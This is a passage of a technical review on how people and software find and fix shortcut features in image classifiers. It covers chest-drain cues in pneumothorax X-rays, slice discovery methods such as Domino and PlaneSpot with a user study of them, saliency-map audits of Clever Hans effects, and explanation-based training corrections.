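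They then edited images to check whether these cues changed the models' predictions. In one test, they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size showed that changes this large were very unlikely to come from the editing alone. In another test, moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they usually appeared in positive ones, raised the odds about 700-fold. These edits give stronger evidence about cause than the comparison of patients with and without drains, because the rest of the image stayed the same. However, each figure comes from one or two images, so the tests show that a model can respond to a cue but don't measure how often the cue decides its prediction.

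A test at another hospital would not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patients' positions carried over from one dataset to the other, and that models could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. A model could use such cues to score well at both sites. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of disease.

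A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, suggests that expert curation can prevent some of these problems. It used classifiers trained to recognise particular cues, and found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists. It found no such shortcuts in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three was the source of the positive Valencia images, which DeGrave and colleagues had combined with negative images from elsewhere. Combining well-curated images with images from another source can therefore still create a shortcut.

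### Whether the problem persists

Newer classifiers still do worse on patients without drains. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained on X-rays paired with written reports. Five did better on cases with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure of precision and recall on which random guessing scores 0. The exception, CXR-CLIP, did no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax on another dataset, so its lack of a gap is weak evidence of robustness.

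In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) re-examined one of the five by training a simple classifier on its internal representation of the images. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in the original audit. The reliability of this comparison depends on drain labels assigned by a program, and when the researchers looked at five images themselves, three labelled "no drain" did contain one.

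Labelling chest drains takes much less expertise than suspecting that a classifier relies on them. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), two data science students with no experience of medical imaging learned what drains look like and labelled X-rays from a second large dataset. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina et al., 2023) extended non-expert labelling to 3,709 pneumothorax images. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) used these labels to train a drain detector that was 97.1% accurate on held-out images, but warns that the detector's labels for other datasets may contain errors.

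Software has also begun to do part of the auditor's work. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a language model is given five X-rays with one visual feature highlighted and scores that feature from 0 (evidence of pneumothorax) to 10 (spurious). The model is told in its instructions that every pneumothorax case in the training data has a drain, whereas Oakden-Rayner had to form his suspicion about drains himself.

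Some classifiers do pass tests on subgroups. Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues tested a more comprehensively trained model in a *BMJ Open* study. Its AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, an emergency in which trapped air builds up pressure in the chest. The model did not perform significantly worse in any subgroup they tested than it did overall, with an AUC difference of more than 0.05 treated as clinically significant. Hidden stratification is therefore avoidable, at least for groups that experts have thought to check.

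Recent evaluations in other areas of radiology have found weaknesses in systems with good average performance. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* compared three lung-cancer detectors with the radiologists who normally read the X-rays first. All three detected more suspected cancers overall than the radiologists did, but their detection rates dropped sharply for the least visible ones. They also raised 0.065 to 0.147 false alarms per examination, compared with 0.002 for the radiologists.

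In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, seven radiologists read X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones break easily. At least five of them disagreed with the tool in 86 instances. They were right in 76, including 52 in which the tool had missed a fracture. The researchers had a separate reference answer, so they could also count the ten instances in which most of the radiologists were wrong, which an audit by one expert cannot do. The radiologists' agreement with one another was only 0.52 per examination before they saw the tool's output, and 0.74 with it. If specialists differ this much over whether a bone is broken, they may well differ over which pattern explains a classifier's mistakes.

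## People interpreting groups of errors that an algorithm has found

An auditor who reads a classifier's mistakes one at a time may never see enough examples of a rare problem to notice it. Slice discovery algorithms group similar mistakes, and a person then describes what each group has in common. The clustering program that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried on X-rays worked this way. The person's description is a hypothesis about the model, such as "it misses stop signs in snow", and a company may act on it by collecting photographs in snowy regions or delaying a launch there. If the hypothesis is false, the company wastes this effort, and retraining the model on the wrong group may make it worse on other groups.

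### How the algorithms form groups

The algorithms need a trained model and a set of labelled images that it has not trained on. Nobody has to list the important groups in advance. The procedure has four steps:

1. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images have similar numbers.
2. A clustering program groups images whose embeddings are close together. It also takes the model's answers into account, so that errors tend to end up in the same cluster.
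3. The program ranks the clusters by how badly the model does on them and shows a person typical images from the worst ones.
4. The person describes the property that the images share.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, take their embeddings from CLIP, a separate model trained on pictures paired with text. Each cluster j has its own typical embedding, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of model answers. The program chooses the clusters that maximise this quantity:

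sum over images of log [ sum over clusters j of P(j) × P(embedding | j) × P(correct label | j)^γ × P(model's answer | j)^γ ]

If γ is 0, the program groups images by appearance alone. As γ rises, it gives more weight to whether images have the same label and received the same answer from the model. Two similar photographs of stop signs in snow may then go to different clusters because the model recognised one sign and missed the other.

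*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot, which uses the internal features of the model under test instead of CLIP. PlaneSpot reduces each image's features to two numbers, since clustering is generally easier in fewer dimensions, and adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third. It then clusters the images by these three numbers and ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors, which favours large groups.

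The source of the embeddings matters because a model's own embeddings may not represent the property that explains its failures. On everyday images, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP embeddings outperformed the tested classifier's own features by nearly 15 percentage points. Their measure was precision at 10, the share of the ten most typical images in a discovered group that belong to the known failing slice. The difference was much smaller when the classifier relied on a spurious cue, presumably because a classifier has to represent a cue to rely on it.

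Both teams tested their algorithms on failures they already knew about. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases in which a model did badly on a known slice, and Domino identified 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Plumb and colleagues generated pictures of simple shapes and trained models on wrong labels for chosen combinations, such as a square with a circle, so they knew every group on which a model would fail. But these scores only measure how well one set of images matches another, and a person may still draw the wrong conclusion from a well-formed cluster.

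### When a hypothesis is correct

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people draw the right conclusions. They judge a hypothesis by the model's accuracy on all the images that fit the description, including those the model got right:

performance gap = accuracy on the class − accuracy on the group

The hypothesis is correct if the gap is greater than a threshold, τ. Suppose a model detects 70% of all the stop signs in a test set but only 33% of those in snow. The gap is 0.37, so if τ is 0.2, the hypothesis that the model underperforms on stop signs in snow is correct. If the model detected 55% of the signs in snow, the gap would be 0.15 and the same hypothesis would count as incorrect, even though the model does somewhat worse in snow. Choosing τ is therefore another decision about what counts as a failure.

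### The study by Johnson and colleagues

The team trained ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs labelled with 91 kinds of object. They planted no failures in the model. They then picked five objects at random from those that the model detected at least half the time: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took the top four slices from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot and, as a baseline, four random sets of photographs in which the model had missed the object, making 60 slices in all.

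The 15 participants were computer science students with some training or work experience in machine learning. Each wrote hypotheses for 12 slices, 180 in total, without knowing which method had produced the slices. Three people saw each slice. Before starting on an object, participants looked at 40 random photographs of it. They then saw the top 20 photographs in a slice, with red borders around those in which the model had missed the object. They wrote one description that fitted as many of the photographs as possible, marked the ones it fitted and rated how difficult the slice was to describe.

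To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the same object by their similarity to the participant's description. They went through the 80 most similar and kept up to 40 that matched the description. For "people feeding a giraffe", for example, the photograph had to show a person, and either the person was holding food or the giraffe had some in its mouth. The researchers did not know which method had produced the slice or which photographs the model had got wrong. They dropped any hypothesis for which they found fewer than 15 matching photographs, which left 136 hypotheses.

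CLIP tends to pick clear, typical photographs, which are easier for the model. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. Johnson and colleagues therefore measured each gap against the 100 typical photographs of the object. They also repeated the analysis twice, comparing the matching photographs with the whole class. In one of these repeats, they ranked photographs by how much better each fitted the participant's description than the name of the object alone.

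| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses | Correct, compared with whole class | Correct, with alternative ranking | Photographs fitting the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% | 12.9 |

In the main analysis, only Domino was significantly better than random errors (p < 0.001). PlaneSpot's advantage could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), and the difference between the two algorithms was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Domino also beat the baseline at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.4, while PlaneSpot did so only at 0.3. Four of the study's authors had also developed PlaneSpot, so bias towards their own method is unlikely to explain Domino's lead.

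The ranking of the three conditions is more reliable than the percentages. Between 53% and 89% of the hypotheses from Domino's slices were correct, depending on how the researchers retrieved and compared photographs. The tests also don't appear to account for each participant writing 12 of the 136 hypotheses and three people describing each slice, so they rest on less evidence than the number of hypotheses might suggest.

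Participants who saw only random errors were still right about a third of the time. They may have noticed real patterns or guessed from general knowledge that models miss small or partly hidden objects. The study did not include a group that wrote hypotheses without seeing any errors, which would have separated these explanations.

The researchers excluded 44 hypotheses that few photographs fitted, so the results do not cover rare groups, which in medicine can be the most dangerous ones to miss. According to the appendix, they dropped 16 or 17 of the 60 hypotheses for each algorithm but only nine for the random errors, although the appendix's counts of the remaining hypotheses add up to 138 instead of 136.

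### Why a clear pattern can be misleading

Johnson and colleagues found no support for assuming that a description identifies a real weakness if it fits most images in a slice. Developers of slice discovery algorithms have often made this assumption and treated such coherence as a sign of success. Across the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, the number of photographs that fitted a participant's description had a correlation of 0.08 with the size of the performance gap and 0.06 with whether the hypothesis was correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for the two algorithms.

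About 85 hypotheses are too few to rule out a correlation as high as 0.3. But there is good reason to expect a weak one, which Plumb and colleagues had already illustrated with zebras. Suppose a test set contains 200 photographs of zebras with people, and the model recognises the zebra in 180 of them. An algorithm that looks for errors may put the other 20 in a slice, and a person who sees only those 20 concludes that the model cannot handle zebras with people. But the model gets 90% of the 200 photographs right, and if it also gets 90% of all zebra photographs right, the performance gap is zero.

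The slice shows how many of the selected errors include people, but the hypothesis is about how often the model fails on photographs with people. To judge the hypothesis from the slice, a participant would need to know how common such photographs are and how often the model succeeds on them. The 40 random photographs gave some idea of how common they are, but much less of how often the model succeeds. Several participants asked to see more photographs, and one wanted to retrieve others from the dataset to test a description before submitting it.

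Software can help with this check. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool that tries to find every example that matches a description, including those the model got right, so that a developer can measure the model's accuracy on the whole group. Johnson and colleagues also suggest showing people counter-evidence, such as images of zebras with people in which the model recognised the zebra, because people tend to look for examples that confirm what they already believe.

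### Different descriptions of the same slice

All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different. Agreement was this low even though two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators said they were. The annotators disagreed about 22 of the 120 pairs of descriptions.

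Some slices had an obvious theme, such as broccoli on pizza. But a set of 20 photographs can share several properties, including the setting, the lighting and the other objects in view, and nothing in a slice indicates which one causes the errors. Some slices also contain more than one kind of failure. In a pilot study, participants could write freely and often combined two groups, as in "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". The main study required a single description, so participants who noticed two patterns had to choose between them. People also notice different things depending on what they already know.

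Participants who describe a slice differently may both be right, since a model may have trouble both with silhouettes and with giraffes beside zebras. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could discuss several descriptions of a slice. The team would still need to measure the performance gap for each description, because neither a majority vote nor a persuasive argument shows how the model performs on the whole group.

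It is uncertain how well these findings apply to specialists. The participants were familiar with machine learning, and the photographs required no expert knowledge. A radiologist looking at a slice of missed pneumothorax cases might notice immediately that the patients had no chest drains, while a student might not think to look for something missing. However, expertise would not solve the problem with the zebras, because a specialist who sees only selected errors also lacks the information needed to judge the whole group. The study also used only one small model, which missed many objects. A stronger model would make fewer errors for an algorithm to group, and the experiment does not show whether people would interpret those slices better or worse.

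### Methods in which a model names the group

If people give inconsistent descriptions, developers could let a model write them. Domino already does this with a simple method that averages the embeddings in a slice, subtracts the average for the class and picks the closest phrase from a list of thousands. In tests with known slices, the correct name or a synonym ranked first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure. Eyuboglu and colleagues left it to future work to test with users when such descriptions are useful.

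More recent methods change the order of the steps. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a multimodal model to list attributes that might cause errors, such as an object's pose, the background or the lighting, and then to tag every image in the dataset. A search program looks for combinations of tags on which the model being tested has low accuracy. Since the images it classified correctly are tagged too, the measured accuracy applies to the whole tagged group. This avoids the mistake in the zebra example as long as the tags are accurate.

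An automated search can produce too many slices for a person to read. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, ran HiBug2 on an object detection benchmark and obtained 3,666 slices. Simple tags also cannot easily express relationships such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". In their own method, a language model proposes full descriptions like this one, and a second model scores each object from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the description. The program keeps a description only if errors become more likely as the score rises. It rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend, and could not confirm "cars occluded severely by trees" because there were too few examples.

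This produced 102 slices. Another language model judged that 74% of them matched a known failure, compared with 36% for HiBug2. People supplied the standard for this comparison. Three computer-vision researchers defined 42 kinds of failure, 21 of them for object detection, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching examples to them. For the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues replaced every error outside these categories with the correct answer, so a method gets no credit for finding a real failure that the three researchers overlooked.

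Some evidence also suggests that the slices are useful for repairing models. Fine-tuning a detector on ordinary bicycle photographs raised its average precision on bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving extra weight to photographs in which a person partly blocked the view of a bicycle raised it to 33.6.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) argues that using a separate model to name a group of errors can misidentify their cause. For one group of women's faces that a classifier had mistaken for men's, an earlier naming method produced the name "native" and Domino produced "man". CB-SLICE instead requires a model that first predicts named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then uses only these to choose an answer. The method groups errors by their concept predictions and names each group after the concepts that most affect which errors belong to it.

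In one example, a model mistook some land birds photographed against water for water birds. The model classified about 80% of such pictures correctly, so the background alone, which a person might blame, does not explain the errors. CB-SLICE pointed to the model's mistaken prediction that the birds were "medium size". In the dataset, about 94% of the "medium size" labels belonged to water birds. The method depends on a complete and accurate set of concepts. It also forms groups only from errors, so a developer still has to check how well the model classifies other images with the same concepts.

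*ProbeLLM* (2026), which applies a similar approach to language models, deals with part of this problem. The language model that names a cluster of failures also receives similar questions that the tested model answered correctly, which can help it avoid describing the cluster too broadly.

Researchers have tested these newer methods with people much less thoroughly than Johnson and colleagues tested Domino and PlaneSpot. Chen and colleagues report that HiBug2 finds more coherent and precise slices than earlier methods and leads to better repairs, but these results do not show whether people draw correct conclusions about a model from the slices. Zhang and colleagues built an interactive tool in which users choose hypotheses to test, but their measurements are of the automated version. Konforti and colleagues scored CB-SLICE on known slices and assessed newly found ones only through examples.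 *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) reports that its measures agree with human judgement, which supports the measures but does not test what a developer would conclude from the failures it finds.

Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, ask people for a simpler judgement. An annotator says whether selected errors belong to the same pattern, or "slice", and a program uses the answers to find other errors like them. In experiments on classifying toxic comments, the best methods for selecting errors achieved competitive accuracy on several slices with only 2% to 10% of the available slice labels. Developers must still measure how often the model fails on all comments of that kind, because the annotator only judges which errors belong together.

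## Checking and correcting the features a model relies on

A model can rely on a spurious feature and still answer correctly, and grouping its errors cannot expose the feature while that lasts. For example, a classifier that recognises horses by a mark on the photograph makes no mistakes while the mark is there. To find such a feature before it causes errors, someone has to examine how the model reaches its correct answers, usually with a saliency map, and judge whether the highlighted regions are relevant to the task. Tocchetti and colleagues' proposal for diagnosing models with human knowledge depends on this judgement. Researchers have tested how well people make it and whether engineers can use it to correct a model.

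### A horse classifier and a photographer's tag

Reliance on an unintended cue is often called a "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was responding to his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see their faces.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found the same effect in a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. They compared a deep neural network with an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier. Both recognised horses accurately. To see which pixels each model used, the team applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output score and divides it among the units of each earlier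 layer in turn:

R_i = sum over j of [ z_ij / (sum over i of z_ij) × R_j ]

R_j is the share of the score held by unit j, and z_ij is the amount that unit i in the previous layer contributed to unit j. If a unit holds 0.6 of the score and two earlier units contributed 2 and 1 to it, they receive 0.4 and 0.2. The pixels' shares add up to the model's output and are shown as a heatmap, which is a type of saliency map.

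The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Few people look through thousands of training images, and the tags had gone unnoticed. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the cause by editing photographs. Cutting out the tag made the Fisher vector classifier much less confident that the photograph showed a horse, but barely affected the neural network. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

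Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so the team developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, to sort them:

1. A program produces a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horses.
2. It shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. It clusters heatmaps that highlight similar areas.
4. It identifies clearly separated clusters and shows them to a person.

The program formed four clusters for horses without human help. In one, the classifier used the horse and rider, and in another it used wooden hurdles and other signs of horse riding. The other two contained photographs with source tags, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. A person still had to recognise the highlighted corner as a tag and know that tags have nothing to do with horses. The hurdles are harder to judge because they often appear with horses, but a classifier that depends on them may miss a horse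 in a field.

SpRAy also revealed a flaw in the neural network that had seemed sound. The network accepts only square images, so engineers had padded the edges of the photographs. The padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue, like the sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing how the images were padded strongly affected its answers. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

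Someone must also decide whether an unexpected strategy is a flaw. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that earned a very high score in a pinball video game by nudging the table, without ever using the flippers, but a real pinball machine would have registered a tilt.

### Correcting a model through its explanations

Once people have found a spurious feature, engineers can try to remove it from the training data. Another option is to leave the data unchanged and penalise the model for using the feature. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, developed a loss that does this:

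loss = − sum over n and k of [ y_nk × log p_nk ]

+ λ1 × sum over n and d of [ A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd (sum over k of log p_nk) ]²

+ λ2 × sum of squared weights

The top line is the ordinary loss for wrong answers, where p_nk is the probability the model gives to class k for example n, and y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The middle line adds human knowledge through A_nd, which is 1 if a person has marked feature d of example n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The gradient, ∂/∂x_nd, measures how much the model's log probabilities would change if that feature changed slightly, so this line penalizes sensitivity to features marked as irrelevant. The bottom line is a standard penalty on large weights.

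In an invented example, a model uses two features to judge whether a photograph shows a horse. "Shape" is +1 if the photograph contains the outline of a horse and −1 if it does not. "Tag" is +1 if the photograph contains a tag and −1 if it does not. In the training data, every photograph of a horse has a tag and no other photograph does. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability, p, that the photograph shows a horse. With two classes and the tag marked as irrelevant, the penalty for one photograph is λ1 × [(1 − 2p) × weight on tag]². The table compares two possible models, with λ1 set to 0.01 and the penalty on large weights left out.

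| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on shape | 1 | 4 |
| Weight on tag | 3 | 0 |
| Probability of "horse" for a training photograph of a horse | 98% | 98% |
| Ordinary loss | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Penalty for using the tag | 0.084 | 0 |
| Probability of "horse" for a horse without a tag | 12% | 98% |

The two models give identical answers on the training data, so the ordinary loss is the same for both. The penalty is lower for model B, which still recognises a horse when the tag is missing.

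Ross and colleagues tested the loss on pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, matching the same network's accuracy on digits without squares.

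People may not need to mark every image. In a simpler test, two rules fitted the data equally well. The researchers had to mark about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, to make the model switch rules. When they included marked examples in every training step, 50 were enough.

Choosing the penalty's weight, λ1, is harder. Engineers usually choose such settings by checking accuracy on held-out data, but this can mislead them if those data contain the same spurious feature. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ1 until the ordinary loss and the penalty are about the same size. If λ1 is much too high, the model does no better than random guessing.

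The penalty can only discourage a model from using a feature, which is not always the right correction. Ross and colleagues describe a model that predicted the risk of readmission for patients with pneumonia and treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma had received better care. A doctor would want the model to treat asthma as a sign of higher risk rather than ignore it. The researchers suggest extending the method to let people specify whether a feature should raise or lower the prediction.

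### Sugar beet leaves and their background

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied a similar correction to a real scientific task: detecting a fungal leaf disease of sugar beet from images of small leaf discs. The discs lay on agar, a jelly used in laboratories. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots, so the task should have been difficult. Yet a network trained on hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph, was 99% accurate. Its heatmaps showed that it was using the agar around the leaf.

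The team corrected the network with a procedure they call explanatory interactive learning. The program selects an image and shows a person the model's answer and its explanation. If the answer is wrong, the person supplies the correct label. If the answer is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks the irrelevant part. The program then retrains the model and repeats the process. For the leaves, the researchers used a version of Ross and colleagues' penalty, applied to the network's last image-processing layer instead of individual pixels.

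The researchers tested the network on ordinary images and on images with a uniform replacement background, so that the background could no longer reveal the diagnosis. Balanced accuracy gives healthy and infected leaves equal weight, so guessing scores 50%.

| Test images | Balanced accuracy before correction | Balanced accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
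| Background set to the average of the training backgrounds | 81% | 87% |
| Background set to the average of the whole training images | 50% | 82% |

The corrected network scored four percentage points lower on the original images but 32 points higher on the hardest altered ones. A laboratory that tested only on the original images would have chosen the less robust network. The corrected network still lost 13 points when the background changed most. It may have continued to rely partly on the background, or the altered images may have been unlike its training images. The researchers acknowledge that they could not completely stop the network from using the background in ordinary colour images.

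The paper also describes correcting a neural network that had learned to use the horse tags. After the correction, the network's heatmaps no longer highlighted the tag, but its accuracy on five object classes fell from 78% to 73%. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the correction had probably removed a cue that still worked on them.

For models whose gradients are not available, Schramowski and colleagues use counterexamples. They copy an image, change the part that a person marked as irrelevant and keep the label, so the model learns that this part doesn't affect the answer. On pictures of clothing with misleading pixels added, one counterexample for each training picture raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, and three raised it to 85%. But in this test a program did the marking and identified every irrelevant pixel correctly, whereas real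 annotators would miss some. Schramowski and colleagues note that even plant experts cannot be certain what a valid explanation looks like in the early stages of a plant disease.

Schramowski and colleagues argue that people have more reason to trust a model if they can watch its explanations improve, as a teacher watches a student's progress. After running a user study, they conclude that the procedure encourages trust or, where appropriate, discourages it. Even a model that users trust still needs to be tested on altered backgrounds, because a person could watch the heatmaps for the colour images improve without realising that the network was still using the background.

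### Whether explanations reveal an unsuspected flaw

All of these corrections require someone to notice the flaw first. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people notice such flaws. They planted one of three spurious features in the training images for a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The tasks were to estimate bone maturity from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds.

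To confirm that a model had learned to use a planted feature, the researchers added the feature to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as faulty if this changed its answer to the planted class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if its answer changed less than 10% of the time for every planted feature.

They then compared saliency maps from faulty and normal models on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. For hand X-rays with a tag, the similarity between the faulty model's maps and an ideal map highlighting only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the saliency method. A person looking at these X-rays would probably see the problem. For the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21.

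The maps also highlighted tags that a model did not use. When the normal model received X-rays with tags, the similarity between its maps and the ideal map was still 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag therefore does not prove that the model relies on it, but it is a reason to edit the image and see whether the answer changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' saliency maps on X-rays without tags, to represent an engineer who doesn't know about the tag. They conclude that the maps would not reveal the fault. The results are less clear than that, because the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four saliency methods, so the faulty model's maps did look different. But an engineer usually has no normal model to compare against, and a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

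The researchers also tested two other explanation methods. TCAV measures how strongly a model's answer depends on a concept for which the user has supplied example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. Influence functions identify the training images that most affected an answer. When the user chose an image containing the planted feature, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it for a faulty model than for a normal one. However, the user had to know to choose such an image.

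Finally, 200 people judged dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible spurious features. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
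|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV clearly rejected the faulty model. Among those without a warning, explanations significantly lowered the faulty model's ratings, from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company would be unlikely to stop a launch because its reviewers were undecided. The people who saw influential training images gave the normal model the same rating as the faulty one, so their caution did not help them tell the models apart.

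*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the spurious feature is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. Its evidence concerns the information in the explanations, which a person may still fail to notice or understand.

### Why a suspected flaw is easier to confirm

An engineer who suspects that a model uses hospital tags can collect X-rays with tags, produce saliency maps for the class she thinks the tags predict, and then remove the tags to see whether the model's answers change. Without that suspicion, she must come across tagged images by chance. If 1% of the images contain a tag and she looks at 50 randomly chosen saliency maps, she has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one tagged image. Even if she sees one, she may dismiss a single odd map as noise.

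Other explanations have the same weakness. With TCAV, the user chooses the concepts to test. Someone assessing bone maturity would naturally test the wrist and finger joints, but Adebayo and colleagues found that results for such concepts did not distinguish the faulty model from the normal one. Software can suggest concepts by segmenting images, but in their experiments it isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images they examined and did not work for stripes or blur.

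A highlighted region also doesn't show which of its properties matters to the model, but someone who already suspects that the model relies on background blur can sharpen the background and test the model again.

Researchers nevertheless used heatmaps to find the horse tags, a flaw they had not suspected. It helped that the tags were visible, always in a similar place and present in a fifth of the horse photographs. SpRAy further improves the chance of finding such flaws because it examines every heatmap and groups the unusual ones together.

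### Developers looking for bugs in a bird classifier

Developers often have several kinds of explanation to use and can investigate as they like. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, observed 18 machine-learning practitioners in this situation. Six had little or no experience of computer vision, five had some, and seven had at least four years. Each had an hour to decide whether a classifier for ten bird species, supposedly built by an intern, was ready for use.

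The researchers had deliberately chosen training images that would give the model several faults. Every training photograph of a gila woodpecker included a cactus, so the model learned to recognise the cactus. It identified monk parakeets by the colour green and pine grosbeaks by red, although female grosbeaks are yellow. Some of these faults caused visible errors on the test images, but others, such as recognising hooded mergansers by the water around them, still led to correct answers.

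Participants used an interactive tool that the researchers had developed using 18 interviews. It included saliency maps, a table of the model's errors and a reference page describing what an expert would look for in each species. It also listed features the model used across many images, such as "cactus", and how often they led to correct answers. Crowdworkers had named these features by describing what they saw in the highlighted areas.

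Two thirds of the participants identified bugs. On average they found 3.5 bugs with suitable corrections, and the most successful found seven. The researchers discussed four specific failures with each participant after a period of free exploration, so these figures do not measure what developers find unaided. The published charts also exclude three experienced participants who found fewer than two bugs, partly because they did not want to examine the model's features. Nobody did the task without explanations, so there is no baseline for measuring how many bugs the explanations helped to find.

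Its clearest finding is that participants, who started with the table of errors, generally did not consider that the model might be right for the wrong reason until the researchers prompted them. A few discovered such cases by accident while investigating an error, when the saliency maps for correctly classified birds appeared alongside. Others noticed "water" or "branch" in the list of features and realised that a bird classifier shouldn't need them.

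The explanations also led some people to wrong conclusions. Some assumed the highlighted features were relevant whenever the model's answer was correct, and so blamed the features it had used when it was wrong. Others formed a theory from a few images and did not check it. One participant decided the model relied too much on colour, found photographs that seemed to confirm this and stopped looking for other bugs.

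Saliency maps and lists of features helped with different faults. Participants could quickly spot a common problem, such as the cactus, in a list, but they needed to look at individual images to understand rare errors. In one case, the model mistook an American goldfinch for a pine grosbeak because the brightness of the photograph made part of it look red. All but one participant preferred visual explanations to text. Only half used the search function, which requires naming a feature to look for. One expert who worked with medical images said the search function would be useful for checking known problems, such as a model that relies on part of a pacemaker.

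A tool could provide the prompting that participants needed by showing explanations for correct answers as well as errors. Balayn and colleagues recommend more guidance in general, because the least experienced participants often did not know where to start.

### Models trained without labels

Clever Hans effects also occur in unsupervised learning, where a model learns patterns from data without labels. Developers often build other systems on these models, so the effects can be present before anyone has specified a task. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) examined one use of such models, finding unusual items such as defective products. The researchers compared heatmaps with marks showing where the anomalies were. Every model sometimes gave the right answer for the wrong reason, and these reasons differed between models. Combining several models reduced the problem, presumably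 because they relied on different irrelevant cues.

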